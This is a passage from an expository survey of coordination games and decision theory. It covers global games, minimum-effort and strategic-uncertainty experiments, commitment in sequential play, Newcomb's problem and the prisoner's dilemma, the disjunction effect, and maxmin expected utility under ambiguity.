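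Suppose the two people are uncertain about the cost of working, which is the same for both. It could be above 3.6, in which case each would idle whatever the other did, or below 0, in which case they would enjoy the work and do it anyway. If each sees a noisy signal of the cost, the only possible cutoff between working and idling is 1.8, half of 3.6, so both idle at a cost of 3. Project B's gains from working, −3 and 0.6, are 3.6 times the gains from investing when *t* is 1/6, which is well below the investment cutoff of 1/2.

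### Beliefs about one's own rank

The cutoff is also 1/2 in a large group where an investor gets *t* − 1 plus the share of the others who invest. A person at the cutoff does not know how her signal ranks among the others, so she thinks every share of them is equally likely to have higher signals and invest. Morris and Shin derive a simple rule from this, in which each person estimates *t*, supposes that every share of the others is equally likely to invest, and chooses the act with the higher expected payoff. The rule gives the equilibrium choice even for people away from the cutoff, whose actual beliefs differ from that supposition.

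If a venture needs seven of ten people and Ana joins, it succeeds if at least six of the other nine also join. The chance of this is 40% if every number of others joining, from 0 to 9, is equally likely, but only about 25% if each of them decides by an independent coin toss.

The rule is also relevant to Harsanyi's dispute with Kadane and Larkey. A player who follows it just maximises expected value under her own belief, as Kadane and Larkey recommend. Morris and Shin point out that in these games she makes the choice that Harsanyi's theory of rational expectations would prescribe.

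*Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games* (Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to very large groups without assuming a common prior or any particular source of noise. The paper defines a person's rank as the share of people she expects to be no more optimistic than she is. Suppose everyone thinks their own rank is between 0.45 and 0.55, expects at least 95% of people to think the same of themselves, and so on through every level of belief. Then the only rationalizable choice is to invest for a person who estimates *t* at more than 0.6, and to stay out for a person who estimates it at less than 0.4. The argument therefore requires people to be unsure where they stand relative to others.

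Balbus and colleagues also show how little repeated confirmation may help. In their example, players around a circle choose between attacking a risky target and a safe one. An attack on the risky target succeeds only if enough others join it. News that conditions favour the risky target travels round the circle, passing each player repeatedly, until it stops at a random moment. If everyone who hears nothing chooses the safe target, then in equilibrium everyone does, however often the news has passed them. The first player to consider switching would expect less than half of the others to have heard the news often enough to join her, and she would lose more from a failed attack than she would gain from a successful one.

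### When the kind of noise matters

Even if only one outcome remains as the errors in players' information shrink toward zero, that outcome may depend on how the errors are distributed. Morris and Shin report that the distribution does not affect the outcome in games with two players and two acts, or in larger groups with two acts and identical payoffs. But Frankel, Morris and Pauzner found a game with two players and four acts in which it does. In a model of currency crises with one large trader and many small ones, the outcome depends on whether the large trader or the small ones have better information.

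In *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games*, Golden (2026) asks when two-player games with many complementary acts have a single outcome as noise vanishes. Golden builds on a 2025 theorem by Veiel about cycles, in which the players take turns switching to a better act and end up where they started. Such cycles can prevent the reasoning from settling on one outcome. Golden proves that there are no cycles if each player's payoff is a value that depends only on her own act, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the other player's act. For example, Ana's payoff has this form if every unit she invests earns the same return and Ben's investment determines that return. Together with Veiel's theorem, this implies a single outcome for any number of acts. Without this payoff structure, cycles can appear once each player has three acts.

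### Public information

Ana's uncertainty about how her signal compares with Ben's disappears if both see the same accurate forecast. Suppose they know that *t* has a bell-shaped distribution around a public forecast *y*, with standard deviation *τ*. Each also has a private signal whose error has standard deviation *σ*. If Ana's signal is well below the forecast, she expects Ben's to be higher than hers.

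Morris and Shin show that there is only one equilibrium, whatever the forecast, if

(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π

With *σ* = 0.1, the left side is about 3.5 if *τ* is 0.2 and 11.7 if *τ* is 0.15. Since 2π is about 6.3, making the forecast more accurate by lowering *τ* from 0.2 to 0.15 can restore several equilibria. If *τ* is 0.15 and the forecast is 1/2, people invest in one equilibrium when their estimate of *t* is above 0.07, and in another only when it is above 0.93. In the first equilibrium, a person with an estimate of 0.07 is 93% sure that the other will invest, because the forecast makes it likely that the other's estimate is higher.

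Public information can have a large effect even when there is only one equilibrium. With *σ* = 0.1 and *τ* = 0.2, Ana gives the forecast a weight of only 20% when she estimates *t*. If the forecast falls from 1/2 to 1/3, her estimate stays at 1/2 if her private signal is 0.54 instead of 0.50. But she now needs a signal of 0.94 to invest, because she also expects the lower forecast to make Ben more cautious, and expects him to think the same of her.

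Morris and Shin suggest that this is why financial markets seem to overreact to central bank announcements. They also cite a 1998 study by Michael Chwe of Super Bowl advertising, which has an unusually high price per viewer. Viewers know that many others are seeing the same advertisement. Chwe found that the companies that pay this premium sell products people are more likely to want if others buy them, such as computers and beer, rather than batteries.

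### Experiments with minimum effort

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiment on such problems. Subjects in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort from 1 to 7, and everyone's payoff rose with the lowest effort in the group. When effort was free, 96% chose the highest level in the last round. When each unit of effort cost a subject half of what a one-unit rise in the group's minimum paid, more than three-quarters chose the lowest level, although everyone choosing 7 was an equilibrium and the best outcome for all.

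If a subject in the costly version expects each of the others to choose either 1 or 7, she should choose 7 only if there is more than an even chance that all of them will choose 7. She therefore needs to be more than 50% sure of a single partner, but more than 95% sure of each of 14 others who choose independently. Pairs who stayed together reached the efficient equilibrium, but results varied widely when partners changed. In *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) attributes such patterns to strategic uncertainty, which traditional refinements of Nash equilibrium do not capture.

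Goeree and Holt varied the cost of effort. In each of ten rounds, they put subjects in new pairs, and each subject chose an effort between 110 and 170. Each earned the lower of the pair's two efforts, in cents, minus *c* times her own, where *c* was 1/4 or 3/4. At either value, any effort level that both people choose is an equilibrium, and both earn the most when they choose 170, so payoff dominance predicts 170 in both cases. But a person who raises her effort by one unit gains 1 − *c* if her partner matches the increase and loses *c* if he doesn't, so raising it increases her expected payoff only if she thinks the probability that he will match it is greater than *c*.

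Choices in the two treatments started out similar and then diverged. Over the last three rounds, effort averaged 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost. Risk dominance correctly predicts higher effort at the low cost, but its predictions of 170 and 110 were too far apart. A model in which people make more mistakes when mistakes reduce their earnings less came closer, predicting 154 and 126. The model does not explain the differences between groups, such as the high-cost session that ended at 112 while the other two ended at 131 and 135.

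For a group of *n*, Goeree and Holt extend risk dominance with a rule that predicts the highest effort if *nc* is below 1 and the lowest if it is above 1. The same rule follows from assuming that each possible number of other members choosing high effort is equally likely, because the chance that all of them do is then 1/*n*. In the costly version of van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, *nc* was about 7. In Goeree and Holt's test of the rule with groups of three, effort rose when *nc* was 0.3 and fell when it was 1.5.

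### Experiments with public and private signals

*Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2001) reports an experiment that tested global games with 345 students in groups of 15. In each decision, a student chose between a safe payment and a risky option that paid *Y* points if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. The required number fell as *Y* rose, and in most sessions it was five when *Y* was 60. In some sessions everyone saw *Y*, and in others each student saw only a private signal within 10 points of it.

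In theory there is one equilibrium with private signals, but there can be two when everyone sees *Y*. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports that sessions with public information were about as predictable as those with private signals, which suggests that having several equilibria did not make behaviour erratic. In both kinds of session, students chose the risky option when the number they saw was above some cutoff. The cutoffs were closer to the global-game prediction with private signals. With public information, students took the risky option at lower values of *Y*, closer to what payoff dominance predicts, and earned more.

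Other experiments fit the theory less well. *Strategic uncertainty and information structures in coordination games* (Trevino and Szkup, 2017) found that when private signals were very precise, subjects came close to the efficient equilibrium instead of the risk-dominant one. People who are nearly certain of the payoffs may also feel nearly certain of each other's choices, although they should not according to the argument from noisy signals. *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (Ioannou and Makris, 2019) found that uncertainty about the number of players affected behaviour more than private uncertainty about payoffs did.

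### Measuring strategic uncertainty

A person's choices between safe payments and lotteries show how she feels about risk. If she also chooses between the same safe payments and a coordination game, comparing the two sets of choices shows what she believes about the other players. Suppose a 2/3 chance of 15 euros is worth 7.50 euros to her. If a coordination game that pays 15 euros for success is also worth 7.50 euros to her, she is acting as if success had a probability of 2/3.

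Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, used this method with 174 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona and 86 people, mostly members of the high-IQ society Mensa, at a meeting in Cologne. Each person made 40 choices between a safe payment of 1.50 to 15 euros and an uncertain option, without learning any results between choices. In ten of the choices, the uncertain option was a lottery with a 2/3 chance of 15 euros. In the other thirty, it paid 15 euros if enough members of the person's group chose it. The table gives results for groups of ten in Frankfurt. Its third column shows the cutoff for a risk-neutral person who thinks the number of others choosing the uncertain option is equally likely to be any possible value.

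| Uncertain option | Average safe payment up to which people chose it | Cutoff if every number is equally likely | Chance of success when the safe payment was 4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 7.50 | – | 0.67 |
| Game that needs 4 of 10 | 9.40 | 10.50 | 1.00 |
| Game that needs 7 of 10 | 6.50 | 6.00 | 0.88 |
| Game that needs all 10 | 4.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 |

People treated the game that needed four of ten players to join as safer than the lottery and the other two games as riskier. Those who avoided the lottery also tended to avoid the games, as expected if people assign probabilities to success and dislike risk. But most people underestimated the chance of success when a third of the others had to join and overestimated it when two-thirds or all of them had to.

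Subjects also paid too little attention to group size. When success required everyone to join, people in groups of ten were only slightly more cautious than people in groups of four. With a safe payment of 1.50 in Frankfurt, the chance that everyone joined was 0.37 in groups of four and 0.02 in groups of ten. Subjects in the larger volunteer's dilemma experiments made a similar mistake.

For most subjects, the best response to what the others did was close to the global-game cutoff. In the Frankfurt game that needed seven of ten, the probability of success was 0.88 when the safe payment was 4.50 euros and 0.22 when it was 6 euros. The uncertain option was worth about 13 euros on average in the first case and 3 in the second, so a risk-neutral person should have switched to the safe payment when it was between 4.50 and 6 euros. Heinemann and colleagues recommend the global-game cutoff for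 people who play such a game once for stakes of about this size.

A person may avoid a coordination game because she thinks success is unlikely or because she dislikes not knowing the probability. In *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022) try to separate these two reasons by comparing games to lotteries with the same possible payoffs, some with known probabilities and some with unknown ones.

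The recommended cutoff is a starting point for someone who knows nothing about the other players, but knowing who they are can be more useful. In groups of seven that needed five people to succeed, with a safe payment of 7.50 euros, the chance of success was 0.13 in Frankfurt, 0.68 in Cologne and 0.83 in Barcelona, where the sample was small. At those rates, the uncertain option was worth about 2 euros in Frankfurt and more than 12 in Barcelona, although the rules and payoffs were the same.

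## When one's own choice affects or reveals what others do

In most of the examples so far, Ana gave Ben the same probability of working whether she worked or idled. If her own choice changes that probability, she needs a separate belief for each of her acts, and the expected value of an act *a* becomes

EU(a) = Σₛ p(s | a) u(a, s)

Here *p(s | a)* is the probability that the others do *s* given that Ana does *a*. Decision theorists agree that Ana should use these probabilities if Ben sees her choice and responds to it. They disagree about whether she should use them if Ben doesn't see her choice but thinks so much like her that it is evidence about his.

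### Ben sees what Ana does

Suppose Ben sees whether Ana works, but not whether she succeeds, before he chooses. In version A of the project, where one success is enough, he does the opposite of what she does. She therefore gets 3 by working and 6 by idling, so she idles, and he works and gets 3. In version B, where both attempts must succeed, he works only if she does. She gets 0.6 by working and 0 by idling, so both work and each gets 0.6.

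Backward induction starts with the last person to choose, finds her best act in every situation she might face, and then works back to the first person. The first person can then treat the later choices as known consequences of her own choice.

When others respond, spillovers that used to cancel can affect the choice. Let *p₁* be the probability that the other agent acts if Ana does, and *p₀* the probability that he acts if she does not. If *s₁* is the spillover on her when she acts and *s₀* the spillover when she does not, her expected gain from acting is

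g₀ + p₁s₁ − p₀s₀

If *p₁* and *p₀* are equal, only the difference between the spillovers matters, as before. The table gives the formula's results for the four cases that shared a belief threshold of 5/6, when the second mover sees the first mover's choice.

| Case | First mover's gain from acting | Second mover's response | First mover's choice | Payoffs (first, second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project, version A | 3 + 2.4p₁ − 6p₀ | Does the opposite | Idle | 6, 3 |
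| Project, version B | −3 + 3.6p₁ | Does the same | Work | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Fishing pond | 5 − 6p₁ | Does the opposite | Fish | 5, 0 |
| Arms race | −5 − p₁ + 7p₀ | Does the same | Stay unarmed | 0, 0 |

When actions are substitutes, the first mover gets her favourite equilibrium. When they are complements, both players in these two games prefer the same equilibrium, and moving in sequence lets them reach it without trusting each other in advance.

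Ana must still judge how likely Ben is to respond in this way. In version A, suppose she is certain he will idle if she works, but thinks he will step in with probability p₀ if she idles. Her gain from working is then 3 − 6*p₀, so she should idle only if she thinks he is more than 50% likely to step in.

Ben might try to change her mind by announcing that he will idle whatever she does. If she believed him, she would work, and he would get 6 instead of 3. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, because if she works he never has to carry out his threat. But if she idles anyway, he would lose 3 by carrying it out. Backward induction rules out such threats because it requires each person's choice to be best in every situation, including those the plans would never reach.

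In a larger group, choosing in sequence can remove the risk that nobody volunteers. Suppose ten people decide in turn whether to volunteer, and each sees whether anyone before her has. The last person volunteers if nobody else has, so the other nine wait for her. In Diekmann's simultaneous version, with the same cost of 0.3 of the benefit, a group of ten had no volunteer 26% of the time.

Acting in sequence also helps when everyone must succeed, but in a different way. With five people, each succeeding with probability 0.9, a benefit of 10 and a cost of 3, each person had to be more than 84% sure of each of the others. In sequence, the last person sees that the other four have worked and gains 10 × 0.9⁵ − 3 ≈ 2.9 by joining them. The fourth can predict this, the third can predict the fourth's choice, and so on. The first person still needs to be 84% sure of each of the others, but she now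 has reason to be, because each of them gains by working if everyone before them has worked.

### The value of commitment

A firm can gain by committing to a price or quantity before its rivals choose. In the earlier example of two Cournot firms, each produced 1/3 and earned 1/9, or about 0.111. If one firm chooses first, it does best by producing 1/2. Its rival then produces 1/4, and the first firm earns 0.125 while the rival earns 0.0625.

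The coffee sellers in the earlier example each charged 4 and earned 32. If one of them sets her price first, she charges about 4.29, and her competitor responds with about 4.07. She earns 32.1 and the competitor earns 33.2. Both earn more than when they chose simultaneously, but the seller who waits gains more because she can undercut the other's raised price.

In both markets, the leader loses almost nothing directly by moving slightly away from the simultaneous equilibrium. Her profit changes mainly through the rival, by the slope of his response multiplied by the spillover. If she produces more, the rival produces less, which helps her. If she raises her price, the rival raises his, which also helps her. The leader should therefore be more aggressive when the firms choose quantities that are substitutes and less aggressive when they choose prices that are complements.

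Bulow and colleagues showed that with strategic complements, firms invest too little in fixed costs for strategic reasons, because an investment that makes a firm more aggressive also makes its rivals more aggressive. Earlier studies had emphasised the opposite, firms that build excess capacity to deter competitors.

Hamilton, Bontems and Lepore (2013), in *Oligopoly Intermediation, Relative Rivalry, and the Mode of Competition*, credit Fudenberg and Tirole (1984) with the same general observation and list several applications. A government that wants to help its exporters should subsidise them if the firms' choices are substitutes, which commits them to selling more, and tax them if the choices are complements, which commits them to charging more. An owner who hires a manager should overreward sales if the choices are substitutes and put extra weight on costs if they are complements.

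The leading Cournot firm needs to commit to its output because it would later want to change it. Once the rival has chosen 1/4, the leader would earn more by cutting its output from 1/2 to 3/8. A rival that expects this cut has no reason to limit its output to 1/4, so the leader needs something that makes the cut impossible or expensive, such as a signed contract. Ana needs no such device in version A because she still prefers to idle once Ben works. Ben only has to see her choice.

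### A prisoner's dilemma between similar reasoners

Suppose Ana and Ben each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

If Ben chooses second and copies Ana's choice with probability *r*, her expected value is 3*r* if she cooperates and *r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 − 4*r* if she defects. She should cooperate if *r* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Backward induction predicts that he will not copy her cooperation, because defecting against a cooperator gives him 5 instead of 3. But if she has good evidence that he returns favours, she should cooperate under every standard theory.

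Now suppose they choose in separate rooms, and *r* is the probability that their choices match because they reason alike. Evidential decision theory uses the same conditional probabilities and recommends the same choice. At *r* = 0.9, cooperating has an expected value of 2.7 and defecting 1.4.

Under causal decision theory, by contrast, Ana should use the same probability to evaluate both acts, because her choice can't affect Ben's. If *q* is her overall probability that he cooperates, cooperating has an expected value of 3*q* and defecting has an expected value of 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*. Defecting is better by 1 + *q*, whatever *q* and *r* are.

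Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished two kinds of expected utility in a 1978 paper. One uses the probability that Ben cooperates given that Ana does, and the other uses the probability that he *would* cooperate *if* she did. These probabilities differ when her act is a sign of his but has no influence on it.

The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem. An agent receives an opaque box and can also take a transparent box containing $1,000. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected her to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (Brams 1975) describes the prisoner's dilemma as a symmetric version of this problem.

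In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that the two problems are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take $1,000, and each gets $1 million if the other doesn't take the $1,000. The prediction in Newcomb's problem need not come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. One way to predict what someone will do is to watch a replica of her in the same situation. The most readily available replica is another person facing the same choice, such as her fellow prisoner.

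Even a poor replica can make the theories disagree. If it matches the agent with probability *m*, and value is proportional to money, declining is worth 1,000,000*m* dollars and taking the thousand is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *m*). Declining therefore has the higher evidential value if *m* exceeds 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, *m* has to be much higher, because defecting brings a larger gain relative to what the other's cooperation is worth.

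Lewis would take the thousand no matter how alike the prisoners were, because taking it makes the agent $1,000 better off than leaving it would, whatever the other prisoner does.

### The evidentialist reply

Evidentialists can point out that among many pairs whose choices match 90% of the time, people who cooperate average 2.7 and people who defect average 1.4. They can argue that if defecting is rational, it is strange that rational people predictably do worse.

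The causal theorist accepts these averages but says they compare people in different situations. Most cooperators have a cooperative partner, and those cooperators would have got 5 instead of 3 by defecting. Gibbard and Harper gave a similar answer to Newcomb's problem, arguing that the predictor rewards people for predictable irrationality.

The reply is stronger when the match is perfect. If Ana is certain that Ben will choose as she does, she can rule out the payoffs of 5 and 0. She will get 3 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, yet causal decision theory still counts the 5 as a reason to defect. Leslie (1991) imagined a universe in two matching halves, where a person who throws a stone can be sure that his double throws one too. Leslie said the person "quasi-causes" his double's throw, and that this is just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that something gets done.

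Lewis would reply that Ana can be certain of what Ben will do without having any control over it. Both sides agree on Ana's probabilities and payoffs, so no further evidence about Ben could resolve their dispute. They disagree about whether to judge an act by the results Ana should expect if she learns that she has done it, or by the difference the act makes to what happens.

The two theories can agree even when the agents are similar. Suppose Ana and Ben had the same teacher, who was equally likely to be generous or harsh. Pupils of a generous teacher cooperate with probability 0.9, and pupils of a harsh one with probability 0.1. Ana and Ben match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which is above 5/7. If Ana does not know which kind of teacher they had, her own choice is evidence about it, and she should cooperate under evidential decision theory. If she remembers that the teacher was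 generous, Ben cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever she does, so cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 4.6 on either theory.

The evidential case for cooperating therefore requires a similarity that remains after Ana accounts for everything she knows about her own motives. This is plausible for an exact double working through the same problem in the same way, but less plausible for two people who merely have similar backgrounds.

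### Can Ana predict her own choice?

In a prisoner's dilemma, a causal theorist can recommend defecting without knowing *q*, because defecting is better at every *q*. When no act dominates, the recommendation depends on *q*, which may itself depend on how likely Ana thinks she is to choose each act.

Suppose she and Ben choose simultaneously in version A, and their choices match with probability 0.9. If she thinks she will work with probability *x*, her overall probability that Ben works is

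q = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x

If she becomes certain that she will work, *q* is 0.9, which is above her threshold of 5/6, so under causal decision theory she should idle. If she becomes certain that she will idle, *q* is 0.1 and she should work. Gibbard and Harper gave a similar example, in which a man tries to avoid Death by choosing between Damascus and Aleppo. Death has predicted where he will be, so each time he decides on one city, he has reason to prefer the other.

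Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi denied that a deliberating agent can have such an *x*. They held that she can't treat an act as open to her while also predicting whether she will do it. Levi defended this view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, a reply to Wlodek Rabinowicz. Rabinowicz had distinguished a weak thesis, that the agent gives none of her options a probability of 0 or 1, from a strong one, that she gives them no probabilities at all. Levi rejected even the weak thesis as Rabinowicz had worded it.

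One argument for the strong thesis starts from the idea that a person's probabilities can be measured by the bets they would accept. Suppose Ana expects to lose 0.5 by working, and someone offers her a ticket that pays 1 if she works. She should buy it at any price below 0.5 and then work, because the payout exceeds the price plus the loss. Her top price of 0.5 depends on her payoffs and does not show that she had thought there was a 50% chance she would work.

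Another argument is that agents have no use for probabilities of their own choices. Ana can calculate the expected value of working from what happens if she works, and the expected value of idling from what happens if she idles, without using any probability that she will work.

Critics answer that the ticket shows only that betting is a bad way to measure some beliefs. A person may be confident that she will get up tomorrow even though a large enough bribe would keep her in bed. They also argue that people need beliefs about their own acts to plan. Vavova writes in *Deliberation and prediction* that Alan Hájek considers the thesis implausible and in conflict with mainstream epistemology and decision theory, and thinks only bad arguments support it.

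*Prediction and Decision* (2026) suggests that deciding and predicting are easy to confuse because both leave a person with a view of her own future. But a prediction is based on evidence of what is likely, and a decision on reasons for acting. Ana could know from experience that she usually idles and still have to decide whether to idle today. This explains why a prediction can't replace a decision, but it does not show that Ana can't have both. The second argument also fails in version A, where her probability for her own act does affect what she should believe about Ben.

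### Deliberation that changes its own evidence

In a 1990 book, Brian Skyrms built a theory of deliberation in which an undecided agent has a probability of choosing each of her acts. She calculates the expected value of each act and averages these values, weighting each by the probability that she will choose that act. She then raises the probability of any act whose expected value is above the average. Her new probabilities are evidence too, so she recalculates. Deliberation ends when recalculating no longer changes her probabilities.

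If Ana and Ben match with probability 0.9 in version A, Ana leans further towards working when *x* is below about 0.92 and towards idling when it is above. Her deliberation settles at 0.92, where *q* is 5/6 and she is indifferent. By the same calculation in version B, she moves away from 0.92, so she ends up working if she starts above it and idling if she starts below.

Skyrms also applied the theory to players who know each other's starting inclinations and can follow each other's calculations. One of his rules for updating the probability of an act comes from Nash. An act's advantage is the amount by which its expected value exceeds the current average, or 0 if it does not. To get the act's new probability, a player adds its advantage to its old probability and divides the sum by 1 plus the total of all the acts' advantages.

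Suppose Ana and Ben use this rule in version A, and their choices are now linked only because each can work out the other's inclination. If both start with a 0.5 probability of working, their probabilities rise to 0.69, 0.73 and 0.76, and eventually approach 5/6. If Ana starts at 0.6 and Ben at 0.4, both probabilities rise at first. Ben's reaches about 0.66 and then falls, because by then Ana is more than 5/6 likely to work. In the end, Ana works and Ben idles.

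When all the players stop adjusting, they are at a Nash equilibrium, so the theory gives them a way to reach one without assuming that their beliefs are correct from the start. But they must know each other's starting inclinations and methods of adjustment, and small differences in those can decide who does the work.

A person's choice can also reveal what she herself does at another time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Piccione and Rubinstein's problem of an absent-minded driver. Leaving the motorway at the first exit brings him 0, leaving at the second brings 4, and driving past both brings 1. He can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one. When planning his trip, he sees that always driving on is better than always exiting, which would take him off at the first exit. But when he reaches an exit, he reasons that he is equally likely to be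 at either one and that leaving is therefore worth ½ × 4 = 2, so he leaves at the first exit and gets 0.

He got his estimate of 1/2 by assuming that he always drives on, but his decision to leave contradicts that assumption. If he drives on with probability *x* at each exit, the chance that he is at the second is *x*/(1 + *x*). If he holds his behaviour at the other exit fixed, leaving is then worth 4*x*/(1 + *x*) and driving on is worth (4 − 2*x*)/(1 + *x*). These are equal when *x* is 2/3. This is also the best probability he could choose in the bar if he can randomise, and it gives an expected value of 4/3. The conflict between planning and acting disappears once his belief about his own behaviour is consistent with his choice.

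### What people do when they know the other's move

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested how knowing another player's choice affects behaviour. *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that eighty subjects played a series of prisoner's dilemmas without feedback, facing a different opponent in each game. Subjects cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the opponent had defected, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they did not know the opponent's choice.

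This appears to violate Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under that principle, a person who would defect if she learned that the other player had cooperated, and would also defect if she learned that the other player had defected, should defect when she doesn't know which the other player chose.

Total rates alone do not always show that individuals violate the principle. Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2025), in *The Disjunction Effect Does Not Violate the Law of Total Probability*, give an example in which half of a population would repeat a gamble only after a known win, and the other half only after a known loss. The rates of repeating are 50% after a win, 50% after a loss and 0% when the first result is unknown, but nobody has violated the principle, because nobody would make the same choice after both results.

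They derive a test that uses overall cooperation rates. If everyone obeys the principle, the cooperation rate without information can't exceed the sum of the two rates with information. In the 1992 experiment that sum is 19%, but the rate without information is 37%. So in at least 18% of all choices made without information, people cooperated who would have defected after either piece of news.

Later experiments found smaller effects. Hristova and Grinberg (2010), in *Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, had subjects play against a computer, with payoffs that were either round numbers such as 90 or harder ones such as 94. In another experiment, they also told subjects that the computer had fixed its moves before the session. *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026) reports on 72 students who each played 150 rounds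 without knowing that their opponents did not exist.

| Cooperation rate | Other defected | Other cooperated | Sum | Not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 experiment | 3% | 16% | 19% | 37% |
| Hristova and Grinberg, harder numbers | 12% | 11% | 23% | 27% |
| Round numbers | 6% | 16% | 22% | 20% |
| Harder numbers, moves fixed earlier | 7% | 12% | 19% | 21% |
| Round numbers, moves fixed earlier | 10% | 16% | 26% | 14% |
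| *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* | 20% | 30% | 50% | 36% |

Only the 1992 rates fail the test by a wide margin. Hristova and Grinberg had 33 subjects in one experiment and 27 in the other, so differences of 2 or 4 points mean little. In the 2026 experiment, cooperation was clearly highest without information, but the totals are consistent with everyone obeying the sure-thing principle. *Brainwave Phase Stability* lists seven more prisoner's dilemma games. Cooperation was highest without information in only four, and all seven pass the test. Cooperation has therefore often been highest without information, but the evidence that many individuals reverse their choice comes mainly from the original study.

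### Rival explanations of the extra cooperation

Shafir and Tversky thought that people who don't know the other player's move often fail to consider each possibility separately. A player who learns that the other cooperated sees that defecting gives a higher payoff, and one who learns that the other defected wants to avoid the lowest payoff. A player who doesn't know the other's move has no equally clear reason to defect, and may notice that both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

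Hristova and Grinberg's experiment used round numbers, which should make each possibility easier to consider, and the effect did shrink. Shafir and Tversky found a similar pattern in gambles with no other player, which also suggests that the effect arises partly because people have difficulty thinking through uncertain outcomes. Of 98 people, 30 made the same choice whether they knew they had won or knew they had lost, but made the other choice when they did not know the result.

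Shafir and Tversky also suggested "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence the other player although they know it can't. Telling subjects the computer had already fixed its moves reduced the effect, which fits this explanation. But those subjects spent about a third less time looking at their payoffs, so they may have approached the task differently.

An evidential decision theorist would call some of this behaviour rational. Before Ana knows Ben's move, her cooperation may be evidence that he cooperates. Once she knows his move, her choice gives no further evidence about it, so she should defect. The sure-thing principle fails for her because its usual justification assumes act independence. The evidential account can't easily explain why it mattered that the computer had already chosen, since an earlier choice can be just as well correlated with one's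 own. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, also found the effect after asking subjects what they believed about the other player.

The 2026 study used response times to separate an initial leaning towards cooperation from the strength of the preference that forms during deliberation. Learning that the other player had defected reduced the initial leaning, while learning that the other player had cooperated did not change it. The preference for defecting was weaker when subjects did not know the other player's choice, and this difference in preference accounted for more of the effect than the initial leaning did. Subjects always defected with the left key and cooperated with the right, so some of the apparent leaning may have been a preference for one hand.

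In *A quantum probability explanation for violations of 'rational' decision theory*, Pothos and Busemeyer (2009) modeled the results by combining quantum probability with wishful thinking, in which a person who intends to cooperate comes to expect cooperation. They showed that a comparable model with ordinary probabilities could not reproduce the results.

Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, trace the difficulty to the usual assumption that every uninformed subject acts as if she were already certain of the other's move, which forces the uninformed rate to lie between the two informed ones. Instead, a fifth of subjects might be certain that the other will defect, a fifth certain that the other will cooperate, and the rest unsure. If the certain ones behave like informed subjects and the unsure ones defect 45% of the time, the overall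 defection rate is 0.2 × 97% + 0.2 × 84% + 0.6 × 45% ≈ 63%, the rate in the 1992 experiment. Nasu and Maruyama prove that their classical model can match any three rates strictly between 0 and 1, so the three observed rates can't show that beliefs follow quantum rules or confirm the classical model.

Whatever its cause, the effect matters to an agent who can decide whether to reveal her move. Suppose Ana's payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and her opponent behaves like the 1992 subjects. If she cooperates, she can expect 0.16 × 3 = 0.48 when he knows her move and 0.37 × 3 = 1.11 when he doesn't. If she defects, she can expect 1.12 when he knows and 2.48 when he doesn't. These figures are only illustrative, because the 1992 subjects faced different payoffs. With the rates from the 2026 experiment, Ana also does better by hiding her move, whether she cooperates or defects. In version B of the project,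 however, she should make sure that Ben sees her working.

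## Choosing without a definite probability for others' acts

Suppose Ana looks up Ben's last 20 projects. The records show that he worked on 15 and idled on one, but the other four records are missing. He therefore worked on between 15 and 19 of the projects, or 75% to 95%. Ana has no basis for choosing a probability within that range, which includes her threshold of 5/6 (about 83%).

Ambiguity is uncertainty that an agent can't express as a single probability. It can arise when people learn only part of what others did. Koessler and Pahlke (2025), in *Feedback design in games with ambiguity-averse players*, give the example of volunteers on platforms such as Wikipedia, who may learn that just enough people volunteered, or one too few, but not how often people volunteer.

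### The lowest expected value

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls. A second holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People often don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer the first urn. No single probability fits these preferences, because black and red would each have to be less than 50% likely in the second urn.

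Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that such a person considers a set of probabilities and chooses the act whose lowest expected utility over that set is highest. This rule is called maxmin expected utility. They prove that a person follows it if her preferences meet certain conditions. One is that if she is indifferent between two acts, she likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, if she tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on in the second urn, she has an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

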